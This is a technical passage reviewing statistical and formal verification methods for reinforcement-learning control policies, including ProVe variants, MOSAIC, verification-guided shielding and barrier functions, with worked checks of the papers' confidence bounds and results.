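$$P(\hat r>r)\le 2^{-\beta}.$$

This guarantee is weak for a single run, so CountingProVe makes $t$ independent runs and reports the smallest estimate, which is too high only if every run's estimate is too high. The reported value is therefore a valid lower bound with probability at least $1-2^{-\beta t}$. To get an upper bound, we use the same procedure to find a lower bound on the safe rate and subtract it from 1.

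Marzari and colleagues set $\beta=0.02$ and $t=350$, so $\beta t=7$ and each bound fails with probability at most $1/128$, which gives at least 99.2 per cent confidence in each. The union bound, which adds up the chances of separate failures, guarantees only $1-2/128$, or 98.4 per cent, confidence that both hold, although the paper claims 99.2 per cent. Guaranteeing 99 per cent for the pair would take 383 runs per bound instead of 350. The true confidence may well be above 99 per cent already, because Markov's inequality is crude, but the proof doesn't establish this.

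The table gives some of the results. Apart from the ACAS Xu networks, the networks are small ones with random weights.

| Network | Inputs | Exact rate (%) | CountingProVe (%) | Time (min) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model_2_20 | 2 | 20.78 | 19.7–22.6 | 42 |
| Model_2_56 | 2 | 55.22 | 54.13–57.5 | 34 |
| Model_5_09 | 5 | not finished | 8.42–13.2 | 122 |
| Model_10_76 | 10 | not finished | 74.25–77.23 | 300 |
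| ACAS Xu 2_7 | 5 | not finished | 2.35–5.22 | 240 |
| ACAS Xu 2_9 | 5 | not finished | 0.18–2.77 | 239 |

Across the ACAS Xu networks tested on property 2, the intervals averaged 2.83 percentage points in width, and each took about four hours to compute. Where an exact rate was available, the interval contained it.

Much of the width comes from the safety factor. Even if every cut were perfect, the lower bound would be $2^{-\beta}r$ and the upper bound $1-2^{-\beta}(1-r)$. The interval would then have width $1-2^{-\beta}$ whatever the true rate. The settings that the paper tried on Model_2_56, each at 99 per cent for a single bound, come close to this limit when $\beta$ is large:

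| $\beta$ | Runs per bound | Width with perfect cuts (points) | Reported width (points) | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 350 | 1.4 | 3.37 | 34 min |
| 0.1 | 70 | 6.7 | 7.81 | 8 min |
| 1.5 | 5 | 64.6 | 64.96 | 32 s |

Uniform sampling is much better than CountingProVe at estimating the violation rate. The paper compares CountingProVe only with exact counters, but on ACAS Xu 2_7, uniform sampling gave a narrower interval in half a second than CountingProVe did in four hours. CountingProVe drew three million points to find a single median on an ACAS Xu network. The points it used for the first cut would have been enough to estimate the violation rate directly to within 0.1 percentage points. Even with perfect cuts, CountingProVe would need about 1,500 runs per bound to match the interval width that uniform sampling gets from a million points.

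The difference matters when choosing between networks, which is one of the uses Marzari and colleagues propose. The CountingProVe intervals for networks 2_7 and 2_9 overlap, so they don't establish which network is safer on this property. The plain estimates, 2.65 and 0.3 per cent, are far enough apart to show which is safer. CountingProVe also gives a wide interval when the property holds everywhere. Network 3_3 satisfies property 2, but its interval runs from 0 to 2.54 per cent.

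In principle, CountingProVe has an advantage for rare failures, because with good cuts its lower bound would be within 1.4 per cent of the true rate in relative terms. But it uses sampled violations to place the cuts. If the sample contains none, it cuts at random, and a run that discards all the violations returns zero.

### ε-ProVe and tolerance limits

Marzari and colleagues returned to splitting in ε-ProVe, which produces a map of the safe regions. It first adds a difference neuron, so that a single output is positive where the policy obeys the rule and negative where it doesn't. It then samples $n$ points from each sub-box and labels the sub-box safe if all of them are safe, or unsafe if all of them fail. Otherwise it splits the sub-box and repeats the process, until it reaches the precision floor.

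If less than a fraction $R$ of a sub-box is safe, a random point from it is safe with probability below $R$, and $n$ independent random points are all safe with probability below $R^n$. So if all $n$ points are safe, we can claim with confidence $1-R^n$ that at least a fraction $R$ of the sub-box is safe. The statistician Samuel Wilks published a more general version in 1942, known as tolerance limits, which applies to the smallest or largest value of any function over a sample.

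Solving for the number of samples gives

$$n\ge\frac{\ln(1-\text{confidence})}{\ln R}.$$

To claim with 99 per cent confidence that at least 99.9 per cent of a sub-box is safe, we need 4,603 samples, all of them safe. With 20 safe samples, the number in the 2020 width test, we can claim with the same confidence only that at least 79 per cent is safe.

The guarantee allows some failures inside a region labelled safe, and they may all be in one corner. A fallback system that relied on the map would therefore need its own protection against those failures.

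### Sharing the confidence among sub-boxes

A map with thousands of sub-boxes offers thousands of chances to be wrong. If each label has 99 per cent confidence, we can expect up to one wrong label per hundred tests. To be 99.9 per cent sure of all the labels together, each one needs a much higher confidence. For $m$ sub-boxes and an overall confidence $\alpha$, the paper requires

$$n\ge\log_R\!\big(1-\alpha^{1/m}\big).$$

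The extra sampling is modest because $n$ grows only with the logarithm of $m$. With $R=0.995$ and $\alpha=0.999$, one sub-box needs 1,379 samples, while 10,000 sub-boxes need about 3,216 each. Marzari and colleagues used 3,500.

However, $m$ in their theorem counts only the regions that the tool returns. The tool also tests every sub-box that it later splits, and each of those tests could have given a false label. With at most 18 cuts per piece, there can be up to 524,287 tests. If we add up the chances of a false label over all of them, 3,500 samples per sub-box give an overall confidence of at least 98.7 per cent, not the stated 99.9. About 4,006 samples per sub-box would restore the stated figure. The tool must also draw fresh samples for each sub-box, because points that led to an earlier split are no longer an independent test of the pieces.

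The theorem also guarantees good coverage, meaning that the map finds most of the safe volume, but this guarantee is of little use for realistic policies. It requires $\varepsilon^d>1-R$, where $\varepsilon$ is the smallest side of a sub-box and $d$ the number of inputs, both on a scale where the whole box has side 1. It also guarantees no coverage unless the safe set consists of boxes at least $3\varepsilon$ wide. With five inputs and $R=0.995$, the first condition requires $\varepsilon$ to be above 0.346 and the second requires it to be at most 0.333. No value satisfies both, so we have to judge coverage from the experiments.

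### What ε-ProVe found

For the two-input network Model_2_20, ε-ProVe took 0.4 seconds and returned 335 safe regions covering 78.50 per cent of the box. The exact counter computed a safe share of 79.1 per cent. For one of the navigation policies with 22 inputs, ε-ProVe took about a minute and its regions covered 64.72 per cent, compared with a sampled safe rate of 67.59 per cent. The average shortfall over all the networks tested was 1.27 per cent.

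The three approaches can be compared on ACAS Xu network 2_7. The times come from different computers, but they differ too much for that to matter.

| Method | Violation rate of network 2_7 | Confidence | Time | Map of regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling, a million points | 2.49–2.81% | 99% | 0.5 s | no |
| CountingProVe | 2.35–5.22% | 98.4% for both ends | 240 min | no |
| ε-ProVe | at most 4.79% | at least 98.7% | 23.6 s | 2,165 safe regions |

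The last upper limit follows from the 95.69 per cent of the box that ε-ProVe labelled safe. Since up to 0.5 per cent of each region may fail, the guaranteed safe rate is 95.21 per cent. Plain sampling gives a tighter estimate of the rate but doesn't map the safe regions.

To test the labels, Marzari and colleagues ran ProVe on the 252 regions labelled safe for another two-input network. It found violations in two of them, covering 0.031 per cent of one and 0.0488 per cent of the other. The paper compares these shares with a limit of 0.05 per cent, but the correct limit for $R=0.995$ is 0.5 per cent, so even the larger share was about a tenth of what the guarantee allows. Undecided pieces could contain more violations.

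On ACAS Xu 3_3 and one navigation policy, all the first samples were safe, so ε-ProVe labelled the whole box a single safe region. The paper's table lists a safe rate of 100 per cent, but 3,500 safe samples show only that at least 99.8 per cent of a box is safe, at 99.9 per cent confidence. VeriNet, a separate formal verifier, proved that the property holds throughout both boxes.

Sampling can find large regions that are probably safe, and a sound verifier can then try to prove each one safe. Any region it can't settle keeps its statistical label. The verifier no longer has to search for suitable regions, though proving one safe may still require splitting it many times.

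### Sampled ranges inside linear bounds

CROWN uses a range for each hidden neuron to calculate its linear bounds. PT-LiRPA, a 2025 method by Marzari and colleagues, estimates these ranges by sampling and then calculates the linear bounds as usual.

The effect can be large even in a tiny network. In the earlier example with two hidden layers of two neurons, estimating the hidden ranges from 10,000 samples narrows CROWN's output range from $[-42,24.3]$ to $[-34.4,24.23]$. The true range is about $[-33,18.9]$, so sampling removes most of the overestimation at the lower end but almost none at the upper end.

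The paper gives two guarantees. The weaker one uses tolerance limits and says that, with a chosen confidence, the linear bounds hold for at least a fraction $R$ of the box. The neurons have to share both the confidence and the permitted failures. If $\psi$ is the overall confidence and $m$ the number of neurons, each neuron needs

$$n\ge\frac{\ln(1-\psi^{1/m})}{\ln\!\big(1-(1-R)/m\big)}$$

independent samples. For $R=0.999$ and $\psi=0.99$, the small example needs about 24,000 samples per neuron, although the paper describes 10,000 as sufficient. By the same formula, 10,000 samples support $R=0.9976$. The requirement grows quickly with the network. With 2,048 neurons, even 350,000 samples per neuron support only about 93 per cent of the box.

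The stronger guarantee covers every input in the box. It requires widening each sampled range by a margin that depends on the gaps between the most extreme samples, using a formula from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima and minima. If each end of a range is wrong with probability at most $p$, all $m$ ranges are right with probability at least $1-2mp$.

This guarantee assumes that the extreme values follow a particular type of distribution and that there are enough samples to estimate its shape. A sample can't fully check these assumptions. For 99 per cent confidence with 2,048 neurons, $p$ must be about 2.4 in a million. In the paper's own example, the margin fell short when Marzari and colleagues applied the corrected ranges directly to the output of the small network. They got $[-34.02,18.83]$, which just misses the true maximum of 18.89. The final linear bounds did contain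 the true range, because the lines that replace ReLU add some slack.

The overall confidence must also account for splitting. The algorithm makes new estimates for every sub-box, but the stated overall confidence remains $1-2mp$. With $K$ sub-boxes, the union bound gives only $1-2mpK$.

The main experiments measure how far the pixels of an image can change before the method can no longer certify the network's answer. Across seven networks and ten images for each, PT-LiRPA certified changes 1.6 to 3.6 times as large as CROWN did. In a test on one network, the advantage over newer versions of CROWN was smaller but still at least 1.5-fold. Sampling added less than half a second to the total time for each network. These results concern image classifiers, so they don't show how much the method would improve estimates of a policy's violation rate. CROWN can't confirm the larger changes, so their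 certification depends entirely on the statistical argument.

### Fewer and larger regions

ε-ProVe can return thousands of small regions, which take up memory and are hard for people to interpret. Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2026), in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, introduced RF-ProVe to find fewer and larger ones. (The preimage of an output is the set of inputs that produce it.)

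RF-ProVe labels 20,000 random points by running the network on them. It then trains many small decision trees, each of which repeatedly cuts the box along one input at a time to separate points with the wanted behaviour from the rest. The trees make at most five cuts along any path, so the final pieces, called leaves, stay large. RF-ProVe collects the leaves that contain only points with the wanted behaviour, tests each leaf with fresh samples, and discards it if any sample fails.

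The second test makes a big difference because a leaf with only a few training points can easily look clean by chance. In Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task, RF-ProVe produced 190 regions without the test, and 3.54 per cent of their volume was wrong. With the test, it needed only 42 regions and the error fell to 0.3 per cent.

The table compares RF-ProVe with ε-ProVe and PREMAP, a tool that proves every region it returns. Coverage is the share of the wanted region that each tool found, estimated by sampling. In Dubins Rejoin, one aircraft has to join another in formation.

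| Task | Tool | Regions | Coverage (%) | Error (%) | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | PREMAP | 66 | 75.5 | 0 | 32.4 |
| | ε-ProVe | 72 | 76.5 | 0.27 | 2 |
| | RF-ProVe | 22 | 76.8 | 0.3 | 4.5 |
| Lunar Lander | PREMAP | 97 | 75.1 | 0 | 85.4 |
| | ε-ProVe | 440 | 76.5 | 0.5 | 12.2 |
| | RF-ProVe | 42 | 75.6 | 0.3 | 59 |
| Dubins Rejoin | PREMAP | 1,002 | 78.7 | 0 | 656 |
| | ε-ProVe | 4,929 | 85.0 | 0.3 | 260 |
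| | RF-ProVe | 136 | 90.1 | 0.3 | 66 |

On the first two tasks, PREMAP reached the 75 per cent target in under 90 seconds, with proofs, so there is little reason to accept a statistical label there unless compact regions are essential. The results favour RF-ProVe on Dubins Rejoin, where it was the only method to reach the 90 per cent target.

The guarantee applies to one freshly tested region at a time. With $R=0.995$, a test of 1,379 samples has at most a 0.1 per cent chance of wrongly accepting a bad region. The paper's estimate of under 1.5 million samples for 1,024 regions matches this figure, with no allowance for the number of regions. If all 1,024 candidates were slightly below the standard, we would expect the test to wrongly accept about one. Doubling the samples to about 2,761 per region would give 99.9 per cent confidence in the whole collection.

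Two other features of the method weaken the claim. First, RF-ProVe accepts a leaf without a new test if it already contains enough training points. Those points aren't an independent sample, because the tree placed the leaf's edges to exclude unwanted points. Second, the regions may overlap. If two regions share most of their good volume but fail in different places, their union has a higher share of failures than either one. Neither problem did visible harm in these experiments, where the measured errors are at or below the 0.5 per cent limit.

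### Policies with memory

Sampling from a box works poorly for a policy with memory, because most combinations of numbers in its memory never arise. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026) addresses this with RNN-ProVe. For a fixed current observation, the tool estimates what share of the feasible memory states leads to an unwanted action.

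RNN-ProVe first runs the trained policy and records its memory contents. It uses these records to train a classifier that separates feasible contents from infeasible ones. It then samples memory contents, keeps those that the classifier classifies as feasible, and counts how often the policy chooses the unwanted action. The violation rates quoted earlier for navigation grids were estimated this way.

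The paper sets the following target, where $V$ is the true volume of feasible memory that leads to the unwanted action, $\tilde V$ is the estimate and $\mathcal H$ is the whole memory space:

$$P\!\left(\frac{|\tilde V-V|}{\mathrm{vol}(\mathcal H)}\le\epsilon\right)\ge 1-\delta .$$

With a perfect test of feasibility, plain sampling would meet this target. Estimating the share to within one percentage point at 99 per cent confidence takes 26,492 samples, however large the memory is. The classifier is less certain because it learns from the histories the policy produced during recording. It may reject rare memory contents that matter for safety, or accept contents that never occur.

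The target is also easy to meet when the feasible memory contents make up little of the memory space. The formula divides the error by the volume of the whole space, but the paper describes the feasible contents as a lower-dimensional set, which has zero volume, so an estimate of zero would always be correct. Even if the feasible part filled a thousandth of the space, a tool that always returned zero would be within one percentage point. A useful guarantee would have to limit the error as a share of the feasible memory.

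For a team of agents, RNN-ProVe checks each agent separately and reports the highest violation volume among them. This keeps the computation manageable, since each agent acts on its own observation and memory. However, according to the paper, the team fails if at least one agent misbehaves, so the worst agent's figure can understate the team's risk. If three agents each choose an unwanted action in 5 per cent of cases, independently of one another, at least one does so in 14.3 per cent of cases.

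## From single decisions to a running system

A proved property covers one decision at a time. The machine's safety also depends on its speed, surroundings, sensors and later decisions.

For example, a vehicle might be driving straight at a wall. Ten times a second, its policy receives the distance to the wall and the current speed. It then chooses between coasting, which keeps the speed constant, and braking, which lowers it by 2 m/s every second. The policy must never coast within 0.5 m of the wall.

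At 2 m/s, this vehicle needs 1 m to stop. A policy that coasts until the vehicle is 0.5 m from the wall and then brakes obeys the rule at every step, but the vehicle still hits the wall at about 1.4 m/s. A verifier would correctly report the property as proved, because the fault is in the rule, which doesn't require braking early enough.

Another policy breaks the rule without causing harm. When the vehicle is 0.4 m from the wall and moving at 0.2 m/s, the policy lets it coast for one step and then brakes. The vehicle rolls 2 cm during that step and 1 cm while braking, so it stops 37 cm short of the wall.

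### Step-wise and multi-step verification

In their 2026 survey, Marzari and colleagues distinguish between step-wise and multi-step verification. Step-wise verification asks whether a policy can choose an unsafe action for a given set of inputs, which is the question that ProVe answers. Multi-step verification asks whether the policy and its environment together can ever reach an unsafe state. If $X_0$ is the set of starting states and $s_t$ is the state after $t$ steps, the machine is safe when

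$$s_t \notin S_{\text{unsafe}}\quad\text{for all } s_0\in X_0 \text{ and all } t\ge 0 .$$

With a well-chosen rule, a step-wise proof can cover a whole run. The vehicle can still stop in time as long as its distance $d$ is at least $v^2/4$, where $v$ is its speed. Braking preserves this condition, because $d$ and $v^2/4$ fall by the same amount. Coasting for one step uses up $0.1v$ metres, so it preserves the condition only if

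$$d\;\ge\;\frac{v^2}{4}+0.1\,v .$$

For speeds up to 2 m/s, the right-hand side is never more than 1.2 m. The property "never coast within 1.2 m of the wall" therefore prevents every collision, as long as the vehicle starts in a state from which it can stop. ProVe could check this property, but the 1.2 m comes from a model of the brakes. If a wet floor halves the braking force, the vehicle can crash even though the proof about the policy is still valid.

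Such a rule is much harder to find for a robot moving among obstacles, partly because its sensors miss things. Corsi and colleagues note in their shielding study that an obstacle can stand between two laser beams. If the beams are 30° apart, the gap between neighbouring beams half a metre away is 26 cm, which is wide enough for a chair leg, so a robot could meet every requirement they checked and still hit the chair.

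### Pushing boxes through the dynamics

A multi-step check with boxes repeats the same cycle for every step of the run:

1. Start with a box of possible states.
2. Split the box until the policy takes a single known action on each piece.
3. Use a model of the environment to calculate a box that contains every state the action can lead to.
4. If the new box touches an unsafe state, record a possible failure. Otherwise, continue with the new box.

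If a piece is still undecided at the precision floor, the check has to follow every action the policy might take there.

The model must give the next state for any state and action. For a pole on a cart, this takes a few equations. For a robot that receives only laser readings, the next readings depend on where the walls are, so the model has to include a map. A proof for one building therefore doesn't apply to another, whereas a step-wise rule about nearby obstacles applies anywhere.

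Each step also starts from the overestimate left by the one before. Suppose a robot is up to 1 m to either side of a corridor's centre line, and its policy corrects half of the offset at every step, so the true offset halves each time. Plain interval arithmetic puts the offset in $[-1,1]$ and the correction in $[-0.5,0.5]$, and adds them to get $[-1.5,1.5]$. After five steps, the computed range is ±7.6 m, while the true range is ±3 cm. This is the dependency problem again, and carrying symbolic bounds through both the policy and the dynamics would solve it here.

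Boxes cause a further loss of precision even when every calculation is exact. If the dynamics rotate a square of states by 45°, the smallest upright box around the result has sides 1.41 times as long. After eight such steps, the true square is back where it started, but the box is 16 times as wide as the original square.

Splitting the boxes reduces both errors, but the number of boxes to check multiplies with every step. Splitting each box into just five pieces at every step produces 78,125 boxes after seven steps. Marzari and colleagues name scalability as the main obstacle to multi-step verification and note that there are no standard benchmarks for it.

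### Bounds on the probability of failure

*Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2020) applies this cycle to machines with unreliable actuators. Its tool, MOSAIC, calculates an upper bound on the probability that the machine reaches a failure state within a fixed number of steps. In the experiments, each action had a 20 per cent chance of running twice.

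MOSAIC splits a box into pieces on which the policy's action is known, then calculates where that action leads if it runs once and if it runs twice. The result is a Markov decision process, a graph in which every move combines a choice with chance. Chance determines whether the action repeats. The choice represents the fact that the true state could be in any piece of the box, and assuming the worst piece every time gives the upper bound. If $\bar p_k(B)$ is the bound for box $B$ with $k$ steps left, then

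$$\bar p_k(B)=\max_{j}\big(0.8\;\bar p_{k-1}(B_j^{\text{once}})+0.2\;\bar p_{k-1}(B_j^{\text{twice}})\big),$$

where $j$ runs over the pieces. The bound is 1 for any box that touches a failure state.

Bacci and Parker tested policies with three hidden layers of 64 neurons on two standard tasks, looking seven steps ahead. For a pendulum, which has two state variables, the graph had up to 160,000 boxes and took about 50 minutes. For CartPole, which has four, it had up to 75,000 and took about 30 minutes. MOSAIC proved a failure probability of zero for part of the pendulum's starting region, and splitting the riskier starting boxes enlarged that part. In the usual version of CartPole, however, a step lasts 0.02 seconds, so the guarantee would cover only 0.14 seconds of motion.

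In *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bacci and Parker (2022) extended the approach to policies that choose actions at random, with probabilities that depend on the state. Because these probabilities vary within a box, Bacci and Parker used an interval Markov decision process, in which each move has a range of probabilities. Suppose a policy accelerates with a probability between 0.1 and 0.4 on some box and brakes otherwise. If accelerating leads to a box where the probability of failure is at most 0.5, and braking leads to one where it is 0, then the probability of failure from the first box is at most $0.4\times0.5=0.2$.

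To find these ranges, they first calculated exact lower and upper limits, $l_i$ and $u_i$, on each action's score with an optimisation program. The policy turns scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides by the total. The probability of action $j$ is highest when its own score is as high as possible and all others are as low as possible, so

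$$\pi_j\;\le\;\frac{e^{u_j}}{e^{u_j}+\sum_{i\ne j}e^{l_i}} .$$

The formula in the paper has $1-l_i$ in place of $l_i$. For two actions that both score 0, it would give an upper limit of 27 per cent for a probability that is 50 per cent. This is probably a misprint, but a program that used the formula as printed would be unsound.

The table gives the main results for policies with two hidden layers of 32 or 64 neurons. Octagons limit the sums and differences of pairs of variables as well as each variable on its own, so they fit slanted sets better than boxes do. "Merging" means absorbing a new shape into an earlier one that already contains it, which saves time but loses accuracy.

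| Task | State variables | Steps | Shapes | Bound on failure | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball, small start region | 2 | 20 | boxes, merging | 0 | 1 |
| Bouncing ball, large start region | 2 | 20 | boxes, merging | 0.63 | 30 |
| | | | boxes | 0.006 | 91 |
| | | | octagons, merging | 0 | 33 |
| Adaptive cruise control | 4 | 7 | boxes | 0.040 | 176 |
| | | | octagons | 0.031 | 152 |
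| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 6 | boxes | 0.057 | 69 |

The three results for the large start region are for the same policy, which never fails within 20 steps, so the bound of 0.63 comes entirely from overestimation. For the cruise control and the pendulum, these figures don't show how much of the remaining 3 to 6 per cent is real rather than overestimated.

Most of these horizons were the longest that Bacci and Parker could check within three hours. ProVe, by comparison, handled a policy with twelve inputs, but only for a single decision.

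### Overriding the policy

A controller can also protect a machine while it runs by replacing bad decisions. Corsi and colleagues proposed a simple one in the ProVe paper. It stores ProVe's list of violating sub-boxes and checks at every step whether the current input is in one of them. If it is, the controller overrides the policy.

The search has to finish before the machine's next action is due. The robot arm takes about 0.01 seconds to turn a joint by 2 degrees. At the arm's low violation rates, searching the complete list always took less time than that. Corsi and colleagues calculated that at a violation rate of about 12 per cent, the search would take about 1.02 seconds, or roughly a hundred steps of the arm, which makes the method impractical.

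This limit applies to searching the whole list entry by entry. ProVe creates its sub-boxes by repeated halving, so a program that records the cuts could follow them to the right sub-box with one comparison per cut. For an arm policy with nine inputs, each halved eight times, this takes at most 72 comparisons. MOSAIC stores its boxes in a searchable tree for a similar reason.

For a rule about a single decision, the controller doesn't need the list of regions. It can let the policy choose an action, then check whether the input is in the property's box and the action is the forbidden one. This takes two comparisons per input variable and one for the action, and it catches every violation. The list is more useful when checking an action takes a lot of computation, or when engineers want to know in advance where the override will act.

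If the controller does use a list, it must treat undecided sub-boxes as violating, because they may contain failing inputs. For the toy network after four rounds, a list of only the violating sub-boxes would miss about a third of the failures. Adding the undecided sub-boxes catches them all, but the controller then overrides the policy on 31.3 per cent of the box, when the rule fails on only 25 per cent.

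Storing the proved sub-boxes and overriding the policy everywhere else in the property's box is safer still. ProVe's splitting formula, as printed, leaves gaps between sub-boxes. An input in one of these gaps would trigger the override, whereas a check against a list of violating sub-boxes would miss it.

The fallback action must satisfy every rule that applies to the current input, not just the one that triggered the override. The controller could take the highest-scoring action that no rule forbids, but the rules may forbid every action. ProVe's navigation robot moves at constant speed, and its policy can only choose to go straight, turn left or turn right, none of which stops the robot. In a dead end, rules against moving towards nearby obstacles could forbid all three, and the fallback would then have to come from outside the policy's list of actions.

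The fallback must also leave the machine in a state from which another safe action is available. Braking does this for the vehicle only if the distance is still at least $v^2/4$ when the controller takes over. Stopping suits a robot arm better than a boat, which drifts, and an aircraft can't stop in flight. A safe fallback can still leave the machine stuck if the policy chooses the same forbidden action at every step and the controller always replaces it with a stop.

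### Shielding only the unproved regions

A shield is a more general version of this controller. Engineers write the requirements in temporal logic, which can express conditions over several steps, such as never choosing the same action three times in a row. A program then turns the requirements into a shield, which checks each action and replaces any that would violate them.

Checking every action can be slow. In Corsi and colleagues' experiments with Particle World, a simple two-dimensional navigation task, a permanently active shield prevented all collisions but made the computation take 31 to 40 times as long. It replaced only 5 to 11 per cent of the actions. Verification-guided shielding leaves the shield off wherever a verifier has proved the policy safe. It works as follows:

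1. ε-ProVe splits the input space and labels each region as probably safe or unsafe.
2. The exact solver Marabou checks the probably safe regions. If it finds a failing input, the region becomes unsafe.
3. A clustering program combines the unsafe regions into fewer, larger ones.
4. An optional step rewrites these regions as a compact logical formula.
5. At run time, a program checks whether the current input is in an unsafe region, and runs the shield only if it is.

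Clustering is necessary because Particle World had about 60,000 unsafe regions on average, and searching them all would cancel much of the saving. The combined regions can include some safe inputs, which gives the shield extra work but doesn't reduce safety. The researchers left the fourth step out of their timing tests because it made the search slightly slower.

The proofs take most of the preparation time. On a cluster with 160 processors, Marabou took 1.4 to 2.3 hours per policy, while ε-ProVe took four to eight minutes and generating the shield took under three seconds. The running times below were measured on a laptop and are given as multiples of the time without a shield.

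| Task | Steps with the guided shield active | Full shield | Guided shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particle World, five policies | 29–45% | 31–40× | 13–22× |
| Robot navigation, two policies | 53–62% | 4.4–4.8× | 3.5–3.6× |
| Robot navigation, three policies | 1–3% | 4.5–4.6× | 1.5–1.8× |

The search for the right region accounts for part of the remaining time. In one navigation policy, the shield was active for 1.3 per cent of the steps. By itself, this would raise the running time to about 1.05 times the original, but the measured figure was 1.6. The search therefore took roughly half as long as running the policy. (This is only an estimate, because the length of the episodes also affects the figures.)

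Corsi and colleagues gave each shield 1,000 formulas to check, and say that this number changes the absolute running time but not the relative gain. That can't be true in general, because the search takes the same time however fast the shield is. With a fast enough shield, the search would take longer than the checks it avoids. Particle World's own requirement is one such case, because a direct comparison could check that the agent doesn't move farther towards an obstacle than the distance to it. The experiment is better evidence for tasks whose requirements are slow to check.

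The guarantee is weaker for robot navigation, where the researchers skipped the Marabou step to save time and relied on ε-ProVe's statistical labels. A region labelled safe could therefore contain failing inputs, and the shield would be off when the robot encountered them. Their comparison of the two shields covers computing time but not collisions.

Switching the shield off is valid if each requirement concerns only the current input and action. A requirement over several steps also depends on what the machine did earlier, so a proof about the current input isn't enough. Corsi and colleagues acknowledge that the shield needs a correct description of how actions affect the environment.

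### Barrier functions from enumerated regions

Control barrier functions correct an action by as little as possible instead of replacing it. A barrier function $h$ is positive when the machine is safely inside its allowed states and zero at their edge. In its simplest form, the control system maintains

$$\dot h+\alpha h\ge 0,$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. Well inside the allowed states, $h$ may fall quickly. At the edge, it may not fall at all.

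For a robot at distance $d$ from an obstacle, with a required clearance $c$, a suitable function is $h=d^2-c^2$. If the robot drives straight at the obstacle with speed $v$, then $\dot h=-2dv$, and the condition becomes

$$v\;\le\;\frac{\alpha\,(d^2-c^2)}{2d} .$$

With a clearance of 0.5 m and $\alpha=1$ per second, the robot may approach at 0.67 m/s from 1.5 m away but only at 0.09 m/s from 0.6 m. This condition protects the robot for the whole run, not just for one decision, provided that the model of its movement is accurate and the robot can always slow down or turn as required.

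*Designing Control Barrier Function via Probabilistic Enumeration for Safe Reinforcement Learning Navigation* describes how to build such a function from a policy's unsafe regions. The researchers recorded the readings and actions that led to collisions during training. They defined a safety property for a small neighbourhood around each recorded case and used ε-ProVe to find the unsafe parts. At run time, an optimiser looks for the smallest change to the policy's forward and turning speeds that satisfies the barrier condition, and leaves the speeds unchanged if they already satisfy it.

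The simulated tests used a TurtleBot 3 indoors and a boat exposed to drift, sensor noise and other disturbances. The policies came from three training methods: one ignored collisions, one penalised them, and one tried to hold them at zero. All three kinds of policy still collided after training. With the barrier function, none did in 100 test runs. Success rates also rose, partly because policies that had been getting stuck, sometimes in open space, could now move on.

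The researchers tested the three best policies from the method that tried to avoid all collisions on a real TurtleBot. With the barrier function, the success rate rose from 72.7 to 100 per cent and the collision rate fell from 24.9 per cent to zero. They describe these figures as averages over ten runs, but neither 72.7 nor 24.9 per cent corresponds to a whole number of runs out of ten or thirty. If the true collision rate were still 24.9 per cent with the barrier function, the chance of seeing no collisions would be about 6 per cent in ten runs and about one in 5,000 in thirty.

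The tests compare each policy with and without the whole correction system, so they don't show how much the enumerated regions contributed. The barrier function also enforces a minimum distance from every obstacle the sensors detect. A barrier function that enforced only this distance might have prevented the same collisions, and it would have needed no verification.

The published formulas also need correcting. The clearance is

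$$c=\max\!\big(\sigma,\ \lVert p-p_{\text{area}}\rVert^2\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is a minimum distance, $p$ the robot's position and $p_{\text{area}}$ the centre of an unsafe area. Taken literally, a robot 3 m from an unsafe area would have to stay 9 m from any obstacle, while one at the centre of the area would need only the minimum clearance. The formula also compares a length with a squared length, so the program presumably calculates something else.

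The construction of the safe set also has a gap. It removes each unsafe region from its own neighbourhood and then joins the remaining parts. If two neighbourhoods overlap, a point removed from one can return as part of the other. Removing all the unsafe regions after joining the neighbourhoods would fix this.

The researchers call their use of ε-ProVe conservative because treating a safe area as unsafe does no harm. But it is conservative only if they also remove the mixed areas that ε-ProVe couldn't label. And they search only around collisions that occurred in training, so the policy can have other unsafe regions that the barrier function doesn't include.

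### Retraining on the violating regions

Overriding a policy doesn't correct its mistakes, but the violating regions could also provide training examples to correct them. If a rule fails on 0.05 per cent of its box, uniform sampling from the box finds a failing input about once in 2,000 draws, while every point in a violated sub-box fails.

A training program could adjust the weights directly until an allowed action outscores the forbidden one at these points. It could also start new episodes in situations that produce these readings and let the policy learn from the usual rewards and penalties. The second method gives the policy practice in recovering from danger, but it requires a simulator that can recreate the situations, and it can't use combinations of readings that never occur.

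Corsi and colleagues proposed safety-oriented training in both the ProVe paper and the shielding study, and the survey by Marzari and colleagues lists retraining among the uses of unsafe regions. None of the three publications tests the idea, so they provide no evidence that retraining reduces violations of the tested properties or any others.

Retraining a policy on a list of violating regions could make it worse at respecting limits the list doesn't cover, because a policy uses the same weights for all its decisions. The nearest evidence is the surgical robot study by Pore and colleagues, in which policies trained to respect only some workspace limits did badly on others. That study used penalties during the original training, not retraining on violating regions.

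In their study of adversarial inputs, Corsi and colleagues found that unsafe regions shift unpredictably as training continues. A list of unsafe regions made before retraining is therefore out of date afterwards, and so are the proofs for the safe regions, since they apply to the old weights. Each round of retraining requires a new check of the whole box.

A useful experiment would retrain policies on some properties and hold out others. It would compare violation rates on the held-out properties before and after retraining, over many training runs, to show whether the improvement carries over. It would also need to measure success rates and collisions, because a policy can satisfy more properties by doing less of its task.
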